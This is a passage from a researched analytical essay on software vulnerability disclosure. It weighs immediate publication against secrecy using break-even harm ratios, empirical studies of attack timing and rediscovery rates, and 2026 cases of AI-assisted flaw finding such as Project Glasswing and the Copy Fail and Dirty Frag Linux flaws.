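*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) comes closer to a comparison, using packages in Maven, a large repository of Java software. Some developers fix a flaw silently, while others describe it openly as they work, which usually makes it public before the official announcement. A fixed version was ready by the announcement for 82% of the silent fixes and 83% of the open ones. If early publicity had hurried the developers, the gap should have been larger. But they may have worked as fast as they could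 in both cases, and the figures measure only whether a fix was ready by the announcement, not how long it took.

Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute also concluded that publishing exploits before a patch did not create a sense of urgency, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. The section "Whether publication brings more attacks" covers their study.

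AI has changed who can respond to pressure. Lbath and colleagues found that Google's Chrome team took 16 to 26 days to fix flaws when the report named an AI system as the finder, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general in 2026. But maintainers had fixed the flaws in only 5% to 26% of the reports that finders sent them in bulk, including those from Anthropic's AI searches (discussed further in "How long a flaw can stay secret").

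### How heavily must attackers use a secret flaw?

Even if publishing a flaw makes vendors patch it sooner, it may also lead to more attacks before the patch is released. The figures from 2010 make it possible to estimate how many additional attacks would outweigh the benefit of an earlier patch.

Let a be the average harm that a flaw does per day while it is secret, and b the average harm per day once it is public. If somebody publishes the flaw at once, the patch takes 28 days and the harm before it arrives is 28b. If nobody publishes, the patch takes 63 days and the harm is 63a. Immediate publication therefore reduces the harm before the patch only if

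28b < 63a, or a/b > 28/63 ≈ 0.44.

Publication breaks even if it multiplies the daily harm by 2.25. It therefore reduces total harm only if attackers are already doing more than 44% as much daily damage with the secret flaw as they would with the public one.

| Daily harm after publication | Harm if published at once | Harm if kept secret until the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 28 | 63 |
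| Twice as high | 56 | 63 |
| 2.25 times as high | 63 | 63 |
| Ten times as high | 280 | 63 |

In the table, one day's harm from the flaw while it is secret counts as 1. In the last row, which uses Bruce Schneier's tenfold example, immediate publication does more than four times as much harm as secrecy. The first row roughly matches the world Hobbs and Dodd described, in which the rogues already know everything.

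The break-even ratio is only as reliable as the two waiting times. If private reports delay patches by just 35%, as Jones described his result, the ratio rises to 0.74. If publication has no effect on vendors, the ratio is 1, and publishing early helps only if it reduces attacks. With the Microsoft estimate, the ratio would be about a third. The 0.44 figure is therefore best treated as a rough guide. Immediate publication does users more good than harm before the patch only if secret flaws are already under fairly heavy attack.

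The calculation also compares publishing at once only with silence. It should also include private reporting with a credible deadline, which might produce a patch in, say, 45 days with hardly any public exposure. The harm would then be 45a, which is less than the 28b from publishing at once if publication makes a flaw more than about 1.6 times as dangerous.

The formula leaves out several things. It treats a and b as constant, although attacks on a public flaw tend to surge when somebody releases an easy exploit. It also averages over all flaws, although a few cause most of the damage. Vendors already fixed severe flaws faster, so publication may have had less time to save on those. A rushed patch may also fail, as IBM's did, and the harm then continues after the vendor has announced a fix. Finally, the formula omits any long-term benefit if fear of publication leads vendors to write safer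 software, which Schneier would count as one of the main reasons to publish.

The largest omission is the patch gap, which Willis (2025) counts as part of the time a flaw stays unfixed. Suppose users take another 30 days to install the patch. If the flaw has been public all along, attackers already have exploits and keep doing harm at the full rate b. If it was secret, they first have to work out an exploit from the patch, and might do half as much harm over those 30 days. The total harm is then 58b with immediate publication and 63a + 15b with secrecy, so the break-even ratio rises from 0.44 to 0.68.

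That extra advantage for secrecy depends on attackers needing time to work back from a patch to the flaw. If AI lets them do it within hours, they will attack at nearly the full rate under either policy, and the ratio will fall back towards 0.44. Early warning could lower the ratio further if four weeks of worrying about a flaw leads users to install the patch on the day it appears.

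## Whether publication brings more attacks

Publication probably makes attacks happen sooner and spreads them to more targets, but it is less clear whether it increases the total number. Nobody has properly counted the attacks on secret flaws, because most sensors recognise an attack only after somebody has described the flaw behind it. The break-even ratio from "Whether publication makes vendors fix flaws faster" compares the harm a flaw does while it is secret with the harm it does once it is public, and researchers have measured the public harm far better.

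### Existence, details and exploit code

People who argue about publication often mean different things by it. Someone can announce that a flaw exists, explain how it works, or release a working exploit. In 1994, 8lgm announced flaws but withheld the exploit details. An announcement shows attackers where to look, an explanation saves them from having to find the flaw themselves, and a working exploit lets them attack with little of the skill they would otherwise need.

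Publishing a flaw and publishing an exploit for it are hard to study separately because they tend to come close together. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) followed 75,807 flaws over six years. Only 3,164 of them, about 4%, had a public exploit. The median time until that exploit came out was two days, though the mean was 91 days because some took much longer. If attacks rise a week after a flaw and its exploit both become public, the timing can't show which of the two the attackers needed. For the other 96%, attackers would have had to write their own exploit.

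### Why attacks on secret flaws go uncounted

An intrusion detection system watches network traffic for signatures, patterns that mark an attack on a particular flaw. Antivirus software does much the same with files. Writing a signature usually requires knowing about the flaw. Until a signature exists, an attack looks like ordinary traffic. After publication, security companies send out a signature and their customers' sensors begin to detect attacks, some of which may have been going on for months.

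This detection bias can make publication look much more dangerous than it is. Suppose that attacks double when a flaw becomes public, but that sensors detect 1% of them while it is secret and 80% afterwards. If there were 100 attacks before publication and 200 after, the sensors would report 1 and 160. A researcher who trusted these reports would conclude that publication multiplied attacks by 160.

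The bias also affects estimates of how many exploited flaws were zero-days. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, the November 2026 study of open records, found evidence of exploitation before disclosure for only about 3% of the flaws whose dates it could put in order. It also cites Charrier and Weiner of Google's threat intelligence team, who tracked 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023 and classed 97 of them, or 70%, as zero-days. The 3% figure comes mostly from the dates when public catalogues listed a flaw as exploited, and a catalogue can hardly list a flaw before it is published. A team that follows attackers closely will find more secret attacks, but it may also focus more on the flaws that skilled attackers prefer. The true share could be anywhere between 3% and 70%.

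### Looking back through stored records

Researchers can reduce the bias by storing data and searching it again once they know what to look for. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) did this with logs from the security company Symantec, which recorded the programs, harmless or not, that 11 million computers had downloaded. They took malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws and searched the logs for copies downloaded before those flaws were disclosed.

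"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously identified as zero-days. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the true average may be higher because the study's logs began only in February 2008. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

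The figures in that comparison count downloads of files that exactly matched a known malicious file before disclosure, but antivirus detections afterwards, and a single antivirus signature can catch many variants of a file. The earlier count missed attackers who altered the file for each victim. It also missed those who hid an exploit in a document, because the logs covered only programs. The method missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's own analysts had reported. The comparison therefore understates attacks before disclosure and overstates the increase, though nobody knows by how much.

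The baseline was also tiny, since attacks using the median flaw in the study had turned up on only about 14 of the 11 million computers before disclosure. An attacker who uses a zero-day sparingly keeps it secret for longer, and one break-in at a well-chosen target may do more damage than thousands of random ones. But attacks weren't always rare before disclosure. By the study's count, attacks using two of the flaws, those exploited by the Conficker and Stuxnet worms, had reached roughly 450,000 and 1.5 million computers before anyone published the flaws.

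The prospect of publication can cause attacks. Bilge and Dumitras report that attackers sent the exploit used to break into the security company RSA in 2011 to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public. The attackers were apparently trying to use it as much as they could before a patch arrived. A comparison of attacks before and after disclosure counts these as attacks before disclosure, although expected publication prompted them.

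Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used signatures to search recorded network traffic for attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws, some of which were still secret when the traffic arrived. The traffic came from 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so nearly all of it was suspicious. The recordings covered nine weeks spread between November 2002 and December 2003.

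Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication. When a vendor patched a secret flaw, attacks spiked and then declined. Patching an already public flaw reduced attacks. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication if a patch was released at the same time, and 40 days after if it wasn't. The researchers concluded that patches help attackers write exploits. Attackers may also have been more interested in the kinds of product that get prompt patches.

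The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. In the simplest comparison, which used flaws that stayed secret as a control group, publication added 0.74 attacks per decoy per day, but a regression on the same data gave 0.11. Only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks, so a handful of flaws could have changed the averages substantially. Decoys also have nothing worth stealing, so they attract people who try every address they can find, but not spies who are after a particular victim.

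A much larger decoy network gives better evidence that the rise after publication is real. For *The CVE Wayback Machine* (2023), Pauley, Barford and McDaniel ran about 300 cloud servers at a time, replacing each one after ten minutes, and so listened on 5 million internet addresses over two years. They then ran attack signatures over all the recorded traffic, including traffic from before the signatures existed, and checked the early matches by hand.

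The researchers found attacks on 63 newly published flaws. For about 90% of the flaws, the first attack came after publication. Attacks spiked straight afterwards and then continued for months or years. New signatures can't explain the spike, because the researchers applied the same signatures to traffic from before and after publication. But their servers never answered the attackers, so they recorded only attacks recognisable from the first message, and attackers with a list of chosen victims had no reason to contact those servers.

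Security companies had a detection rule ready before publication for only 13% of the flaws, though they often produced one within days. The team estimated that if a little more coordination had made those later rules ready on the day of publication, the share of flaws with a defence in place before the first attack would have risen from just over half to 65%. This supports the early notice to security companies in OpenAI's plan, provided the companies can keep the flaws secret.

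### Full disclosure against limited disclosure

The studies of stored records cover what happens to a flaw when it stops being secret. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) examined whether attacks depend on how a flaw is disclosed. They compared flaws published to everyone at once with flaws that their finders had first reported privately to the vendor or to security companies. Their data were 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, all clients of one security provider. A seminar summary by Siddharth Bhattacharya dates the alerts to 2006 and 2007.

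Full disclosure brought attacks earlier and to more of the firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same. In an article for the LSE's business blog, the two researchers wrote that attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. They took this to mean that defenders had protected themselves faster and attackers had moved on to other flaws. They warned against concluding that limited disclosure is better.

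Their explanation is plausible, but attackers might also have moved on because they had already tried every target they could reach. Two flaws can also draw the same number of attacks but cause different amounts of harm. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts on each of two flaws, and most firms install both patches at the end of week four. Attackers make 20 attempts a week on the fully disclosed flaw, starting in week one, and ten a week on the other, starting in week three. By the end of week four, firms have faced 80 attempts on the first flaw and only 20 on the second. Attacks on patched systems do little damage, so the timing of attacks may matter more than their number.

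The result on timing is also more stable than the result on volume. An earlier version from 2011, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, used alerts from the same number of clients and reported that immediate disclosure slightly reduced the total number of attacks. The abstract of a 2012 conference version, *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks*, again reported that full disclosure made attacks spread faster but didn't mention volume. The final version found no change in volume. The safest conclusion is that full disclosure didn't cause a large increase in the total.

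Detection bias could account for part of the acceleration. Published details help security companies write signatures, so sensors may have started recognising attacks earlier when a flaw was fully disclosed. The study also can't show how heavily attackers use secret flaws, because it compares two ways of making a flaw public.

Full disclosure also had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws, which suggested to the researchers that attackers take advantage of overworked defenders. If that still holds, full disclosure is more dangerous during the 2026 surge in reports than the 2006–2007 average suggests.

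### When the exploit comes before the patch

Kenna Security commissioned a study of the release of exploit code and supplied the data, which the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analyzed. Kenna sold software that helped companies decide which flaws to patch first, so it stood to gain if exploit code proved a useful warning sign.

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) covers 473 flaws published in 2019 that attackers later exploited, out of more than 18,000 published that year. For roughly a quarter of the 473, exploit code came out before the patch. Attacks on those flaws came 47 days earlier on average, which Kenna's press release, *Responsible Exposure?* (2020), called a "47 day head start" for attackers.

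The study measured attacks from the day of the patch, so a late patch makes attacks look early. Suppose attackers always strike ten days after exploit code comes out. If the code appears ten days after the patch, the attack comes 20 days after the patch. If the code appears 37 days before the patch, the attack comes 27 days before it. That is a difference of 47 days, although the attackers were equally fast. Some of the study's 47-day gap may therefore come from slow vendors and not from the exploit code, but users still face the earlier attacks without a patch.

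Kenna conceded in its press release that published code might only have helped security companies write signatures and so notice attacks sooner. The following year's report, *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, tried to test this using the dates on which signatures came out. It used a longer period, over which the 47 days grew to 98. The analysts reasoned that if attacks had been going on unseen, detections should jump as soon as a signature arrived. For 17% of the flaws, the first detection came on the signature's first day, but that day accounted for less than 0.2% of all the attacks, so they rejected the detection explanation.

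The second figure is weaker evidence than they thought. The chart of attacks covers two years, or about 730 days. If attacks had run at a steady rate throughout, each day would account for only 0.14% of the total, so a share just under 0.2% is consistent with sensors suddenly starting to detect an attack already in progress. The 17% suggests that this did happen for some flaws. Signatures tended to come out later when the exploit preceded the patch, which is a better argument against the detection explanation because early exploit code doesn't seem to have helped the people who write signatures.

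Releasing exploits before patches didn't make companies fix flaws faster either. They took 63 days on average when the exploit came first, compared with 53 days when the patch came first.

Volume 7 also compares flaws that have public exploit code with flaws that don't. Of nearly 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020, 6.5% had public exploit code, 3.7% were attacked, and 1.3% fell into both groups. So attackers used about 20% of the flaws with public code, nearly eight times the 2.6% rate for the rest. Among the flaws attackers used, those with public code drew almost 15 times as much activity and affected six times as many organisations.

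These differences are large, but they don't measure the effect of releasing code, because people write exploits for flaws in popular products, which attackers would have targeted anyway, and sometimes write them because attacks have begun. Nearly two thirds of the flaws under attack had no known public exploit, so attackers often managed without one. The results fit Schneier's view that a ready-made tool mainly lets more people carry out an attack.

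### Dates that record something else

Studies of attack timing depend on accurate dates for the first attack, but the dates they use are often those of some other event. In the first measurement for *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, 40% of the exploitation dates turned out to be the days on which somebody had published exploit code. Correcting this error cut the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86, and further changes to the data and method reduced it to 69.

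Of the remaining dates, 64% were the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Catalogues often add old flaws in batches. CISA's list of known exploited flaws opened on 3 November 2021 with 287 entries, some of which attackers had been using for years. After removing such batches, the researchers found 59 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation came before the first evidence of a patch, with a median gap of 7.6 days. Even this gap is mostly the time between a catalogue entry and a Linux distributor's fix.

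The same problem affects charts that show attackers speeding up. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) presents two, known as Zero Day Clocks. In the first, which uses the European Union's vulnerability database, the mean time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 3.9 years for flaws published in 2018 to five days for those published in 2026. In the second, which uses the first public exploit, the time fell from 2.3 years to about three hours.

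Almost every flaw in the European chart also appears in CISA's list, and the chart dates exploitation by when a catalogue added the flaw. If the dates come from CISA's list, no flaw from 2018 could show a delay of less than about 2.8 years, even if attackers exploited it the day it was published. The data stop on 1 July 2026, so no flaw published that year could show a delay of more than six months. A 2018 flaw that attackers first used in 2024 raises the 2018 average, but a 2026 flaw first used in 2032 isn't in the data yet. Attackers have probably become faster, especially with AI, but these averages exaggerate the change.

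Definitions can also change the numbers. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, an AI-assisted search for flaws (see "How long a flaw can stay secret"), counts a flaw as a zero-day if it was first exploited on or before the day of publication. Under that rule, a flaw counts as a zero-day even if the first attacker learned of it from an advisory published earlier that day.

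### What the studies imply for the break-even ratio

An increase in attacks of up to 100,000 times and an unchanged total can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Bilge and Dumitras compared attacks on each flaw before and after it became public. Mitra and Ransbotham compared two groups of flaws that had both become public, and attacks on both groups could have risen hugely on the day of publication.

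Publishing at once reduces harm before the patch only if public harm is less than 2.25 times secret harm, which puts a/b (secret harm over public harm) above 0.44. Taken at face value, the increases that Bilge and Dumitras found put a/b anywhere from 0.5 down to 0.00001, so only the smallest increases in their range favour immediate publication.

Two corrections raise the ratio, one because sensors miss many secret attacks and the other because a secret attack on a chosen target may do more damage than a typical public one. The table uses invented values for both corrections. Results below 2.25 favour publishing at once.

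| Recorded rise in attacks | Rise in harm if sensors miss nothing | If they see one secret attack in 20 | If each secret attack also does ten times the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 times | 100 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 times | 10,000 | 500 | 50 |

Both sets of corrections for the middle row are reasonable, but they lead to opposite conclusions, so the attack data can't settle the question for flaws that attackers already use. An early warning about those flaws may well be worthwhile, particularly if users can switch off the faulty program. That supports the seven-day deadlines that Project Zero and Anthropic set for flaws under attack.

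The finder can also influence b by choosing what to publish. Suppose that an announcement without details doubles the daily harm and that adding working exploit code multiplies it by another five. If the announcement hurries the vendor as much as full publication would, it leads to slightly less harm before the patch than silence, while publishing the exploit leads to far more. An announcement did hurry SCO in 1994, but none of these studies separately measures how an announcement without details affects attackers or vendors.

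Most finders also don't know whether attackers already know about the flaw. If attackers don't, a is zero and immediate publication can only add to the harm before the patch. These zeros lower the average a/b across many flaws. Suppose that attackers know about one in ten of the flaws researchers find and do as much daily harm with them in secret as they would if the flaws were public. The average a/b is then 0.1, far below 0.44. Unless secret attacks do more harm per day than public ones, immediate publication reduces harm on average only if attackers already know about at least 44% of the flaws researchers find. If attackers use their secret flaws sparingly, the share has to be higher.

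## How long a flaw can stay secret

A flaw usually stops being secret because someone else finds it or because the vendor's patch reveals it. Immediate publication reduces harm before the patch only if attackers already know about at least about 44% of the flaws researchers find, and studies from before 2026 suggest a much lower share. Since then, AI has made it more common for people to independently find a flaw that someone else already knows about, which is called rediscovery, but nobody has measured how much more common.

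### Whether finding flaws uses them up

In 2004 Eric Rescorla, of the company RTFM, questioned a belief that nearly everyone in the disclosure debate shared, namely that finding and fixing flaws makes people safer. His paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, considers a researcher who is the first person to discover a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the vendor releases a patch, and attackers learn of the flaw and use it against people who haven't installed the patch. Call the cost of those public attacks U. If the researcher says nothing, the flaw does no harm unless an attacker finds it too. In that case the attacker uses it secretly, at a cost S, until somebody notices and the vendor patches it, and the public attacks follow anyway. If p is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, reporting it reduces the expected harm only if

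p(S + U) > U.

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p has to be above 80%. This challenge is more radical than Culp's because it applies to private reports as well as public ones. Even when the vendor releases a patch on the day of the announcement, many users install it late.

Rescorla couldn't observe p, so he inferred it from how quickly people were finding flaws. If a program contains few flaws and people find them in random order, new discoveries should become rarer as fewer flaws remain. If the rate stays the same, the program must contain a very large number of flaws, and two people are unlikely to find the same one. He found no clear decline in any of the four operating systems he examined. He then grouped flaws by the year in which programmers had introduced them, and found a clear decline for only one of the four years he tested, 1999. When he pooled all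 1,391 flaws, which biased the result towards a decline, he found that people took about two and a half years to find half of them.

Even at that slow rate, his formula gives somebody about a 6% chance of rediscovering a given flaw in any three months and a 22% chance in any year. Rescorla thought these odds too high because they were based on the assumption that people eventually find every flaw. But he also considered the case where they do, and silence only postpones the harm. He valued the delay at 3% a year or more. At 3%, reporting a flaw was worthwhile only if letting an attacker find it first increased the total damage by at least 12%. He doubted that it would, partly because of a claim that attackers' secrets came out after about a month. Bilge and Dumitras later found that secret attacks had lasted 312 days on average, which makes a 12% increase much more plausible.

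The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people find flaws in random order. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that how often bugs are rediscovered was an open question that hadn't been studied enough.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, looked for flaws that more than one person had found independently. Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited people with reporting 182 flaws. For 14 of these (7.7%), two or three people had found the flaw independently before the patch came out. Where Ozment could date both reports, they were between about a week and more than two years apart.

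The true rate of rediscovery was probably higher. A second finder appears in the bulletins only if he reported the flaw while Microsoft was still working on it, usually for less than three months, and Microsoft credited him. Ozment also expected overlap because people use similar tools and search the same small, security-critical parts of a program, and when somebody discovers a new kind of mistake, others look for more examples. He thought rediscovery justified pressing vendors to patch quickly. But everyone in his count had reported the flaw to Microsoft, so the figure doesn't show how often attackers had found the same flaws.

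A year later Ozment and Schechter returned to the question of supply with better data in *Milk or Wine*. They traced 140 flaws in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers take unusual care over security, back to when each entered the code. Of these, 87 were already there before the study period began in May 1998. People found 51 of the 87 in the first three years and only 21 in the last three, so the supply of old flaws did seem to be running down, though slowly. Their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years, close to Rescorla's most favourable estimate.

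Fewer discoveries could also mean that fewer people were looking, since neither study could measure search effort. Still, the decline persisted when Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They also added nine years of data on the Firefox browser and found that both OpenBSD and Firefox became less vulnerable with age.

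### Two measurements from 2017

Governments need to know the rediscovery rate because their intelligence agencies use unpatched flaws to spy. An agency that keeps a flaw secret for spying leaves its own citizens exposed if a rival finds it too. In the United States, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose each flaw or keep it secret. In two 2017 studies, researchers tried to give these officials an estimate of the rediscovery rate.

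*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) uses data that the research organisation RAND obtained on more than 200 privately held exploits from 2002 to 2016. The public still didn't know about more than half of them. On average, an exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years before becoming public. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. CyberScoop reported that the figure after 90 days was 0.87%.

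The yearly figure looks low compared with RAND's own estimates of how long flaws last. If a quarter of the flaws became public within 18 months, the average yearly risk should be around 15%, although some may have become public without an outsider finding them. CyberScoop also gave a rate of 40% over 14 years, which presumably covers the whole collection, including flaws that the group found shortly before the study ended. It can't mean that 60% of flaws stay secret for 14 years, because only a quarter last more than nine and a half.

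Hanno Böck raised a more basic objection on his blog. He argued that one group's collection can't show how often others find the same flaws, because that would require seeing the others' collections. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that RAND had measured how often flaws become public, while critics of government secrecy worry about a rival agency that finds a flaw and says nothing. RAND would still count such a flaw as secret.

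In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and found that 12.7% of them had been reported by at least two parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

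An earlier version of the study had higher figures, which The Hill reported as 15% to 20% within a year in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. The researchers had relied on Chrome's own labels for duplicates, but many of the labelled reports came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Checking the records by hand lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

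| Study | Flaws | What counted as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 Microsoft flaws with a credited finder | Another independent report before the patch | 7.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | More than 200 privately held exploits and their flaws | An outsider finds the flaw and discloses it | 5.7% in a year |
| Herr and colleagues | More than 2,600 flaws reported to four software projects | Reports from two different parties | 12.7% |

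Differences in the data could explain most of the gap. Many people search popular browsers with similar tools, often for bounties, and the Harvard study by Herr and colleagues counts a duplicate even if it never becomes public. The RAND exploits came from a skilled private group that had strong reason to prefer flaws others would miss. The rates also cover different lengths of time. A duplicate report normally has to arrive before the vendor fixes the flaw, so the 12.7% built up over weeks or months. The rate for a flaw left unfixed for a whole year would be higher.

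A real government stockpile may lie between the two samples. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked a set of NSA tools, and Herr and colleagues mention five serious flaws in them. Others had already used one of the five (20%) in attacks, and the vendor had patched it. Nobody outside the agency knows how typical the five were.

In a joint talk, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Ablon, Herr and colleagues (2017) acknowledged that the RAND results don't settle what a government should do. If flaws are plentiful, disclosing one protects people only modestly, but even a small chance that an enemy finds it may be too great a risk. The evidence was clearer for a researcher deciding whether to publish before a patch existed. All three rates are far below 44%, and they include every kind of finder, most of them honest, so a private report with a 90-day deadline was a reasonable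 risk.

### Duplicate reports and two Linux flaws

In 2026 it became more likely that several people would find the same flaw independently. In April Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a critical flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* recounts his case and quotes someone who handles incoming reports as saying that near-identical ones now arrive within days of an AI-assisted discovery. The Linux kernel's maintainers describe the same pattern, and the security company Wiz independently found the PHP flaw that Calif had found with AI.

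These are anecdotes, and the shop's flaw may have been unusually easy to find. Anand asked how many people had found it and kept quiet. No vendor can know that, but duplicate reports of a flaw suggest how easy it is to find. If eleven people report a flaw within six weeks, attackers using the same models could easily have found it too, so each new report gives the vendor a reason to patch sooner. By the same reasoning, a flaw that took one team months of expensive searching to find is less urgent.

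In late April a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw that let an ordinary user take full control of nearly any Linux system released since 2017. An AI scan had found it in about an hour, after a human researcher worked out which part of the kernel to examine. Within days of publication, Iranian attackers were using the flaw to take over servers.

Copy Fail provides little evidence about rediscovery, because the attacks came after publication, when a working exploit was available. It does show that the older lifetimes are a poor guide to how long a flaw can stay secret now. RAND measured those lifetimes while people searched for flaws largely by hand. Copy Fail had survived for about nine years, longer than the average in RAND's collection, but it took an hour to find once somebody pointed AI at the right code.

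Dirty Frag, a flaw that also gave attackers full control of most Linux systems, followed about a week later. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had reported it and agreed a five-day embargo with the distributors so that they could prepare patches together. Within hours an outsider published details and the embargo collapsed. Kim then consulted the distributors and released his full account before any of them had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed within 24 hours that attackers were using the flaw.

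The Decoder attributes the broken embargo to independent discovery. That is plausible because Dirty Frag belonged to the same class of flaw as Copy Fail, and Ozment had noted that finding one such mistake prompts people to look for others. But Kim had also submitted fixes in public before the embargo began, as is usual for Linux, and an outsider could have worked backwards from those to the flaw. Either way, the five-day embargo was too long, and even a short one is of little use when the fix is already public.

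### From patch to exploit

RAND found that skilled developers took a median of 22 days to build a fully working exploit once they had a suitable flaw. Attackers who start from a patch also have to work out what the flaw was, and defenders used to count on this taking days or weeks. After the makers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, released several security patches, Anand went from the published changes to a working exploit in 30 minutes with a language model's help.

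His exploit could only knock a site offline, which is much easier than taking it over, and React's developers had published an explanation along with the code. The models still failed at harder cases for much of the year. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* cites a benchmark of 898 real flaws for which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then one of the strongest models at such work, produced 157 working exploits and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 120. More capable models have come out since. A vendor can't tell in advance which patches models will fail to turn into exploits, so it has to assume that attackers may have an exploit on the day it releases the fix.

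In Rescorla's inequality, these changes have opposing effects. AI raises p, the chance that an attacker finds a flaw unaided, which strengthens the case for reporting it. AI also raises U, because more attackers can exploit a patch before users install it, which weakens the case. Rescorla noted that automatic updates would lower U and make disclosure more attractive. Such updates matter far more when an exploit takes half an hour to develop rather than three weeks.

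### Project Glasswing

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own products and open-source software for flaws. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. IBM joined in May, bringing the total to 13, including Anthropic.

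Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, measured the results in a November 2026 paper. He compared the 13 firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models, over the six months before the launch and the six months after it. The method compares the change in each group. If both would otherwise have grown at the same rate, any extra growth among the 13 is the effect of access.

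Disclosures by the firms with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm per month on a base of 29. The increase was largest for high-impact flaws, at about 150%. The extra flaws seem to have been new discoveries rather than a backlog, because the typical time between reserving a catalogue number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. Flaws that the firms credited to their own teams rose from about four a month to 32.

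The Chinese firms are an awkward comparison because they are much smaller and follow different disclosure rules. They also have their own AI models, so the result measures the advantage of Mythos over other tools rather than the advantage of using AI at all. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%, and that estimate is less certain. That comparison had to stop in May, before disclosures rose most, because Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in June.

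Mosk also offers new evidence on whether intensive searching uses up flaws. After the launch, outside researchers who had specialised in the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, relative to researchers who hadn't, and about two and a half times as many in other vendors' products. Part of that fall may have begun before the launch. But reports from all outsiders to the 13 firms roughly tripled, mostly because of newcomers, so six months of searching with a frontier model evidently didn't exhaust the supply.

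### What attackers did with the extra flaws

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, mainly because a smaller proportion of the flaws were zero-days. The number of exploited flaws didn't change, so the lower share doesn't show that Glasswing prevented attacks.

If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 published flaws and vendors publish another 1,200 that nobody exploits, the share exploited falls from 1.4% to 0.6% while the attacks continue as before. The number of zero-days didn't fall either. Mosk notes that attackers had probably developed most of that period's zero-days before the launch, so any preventive effect would take longer to appear. Because he had only 13 firms and few exploited flaws, he calls even the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established".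 The fall was clear after one month but not after three when he used the Chinese firms, and clear after three months but not after one when he used the 26 large firms.

The unchanged number of exploited flaws still helps show whether attackers already knew about the flaws that defenders were finding. The 13 firms had been publishing about 380 flaws a month, of which attackers exploited six or seven within three months. Disclosures then rose by at least two thirds, or about 250 a month. If attackers had already been using 44% of those extra flaws, the number exploited would have risen by about 110 a month. Mosk's figures rule out even a doubling, which would have meant six or seven more. The catalogues of exploited flaws miss many attacks, but they would have to have missed more than nine in ten of the extra exploited flaws to hide a share of 44%.

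Attackers may also have known about some of the flaws without using them. And they didn't have Mythos, which was well ahead of the public models of the time. According to an evaluation that Mosk cites, the leading Chinese models did as well on such tasks as American models from four to seven months earlier. The overlap between what defenders and attackers find could therefore grow quickly as strong models spread.

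Glasswing's extra discoveries didn't visibly slow repairs. For flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, the 13 firms took no longer than before to release a fix, and Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors still passed on fixes for the firms' flaws in a median of one day.

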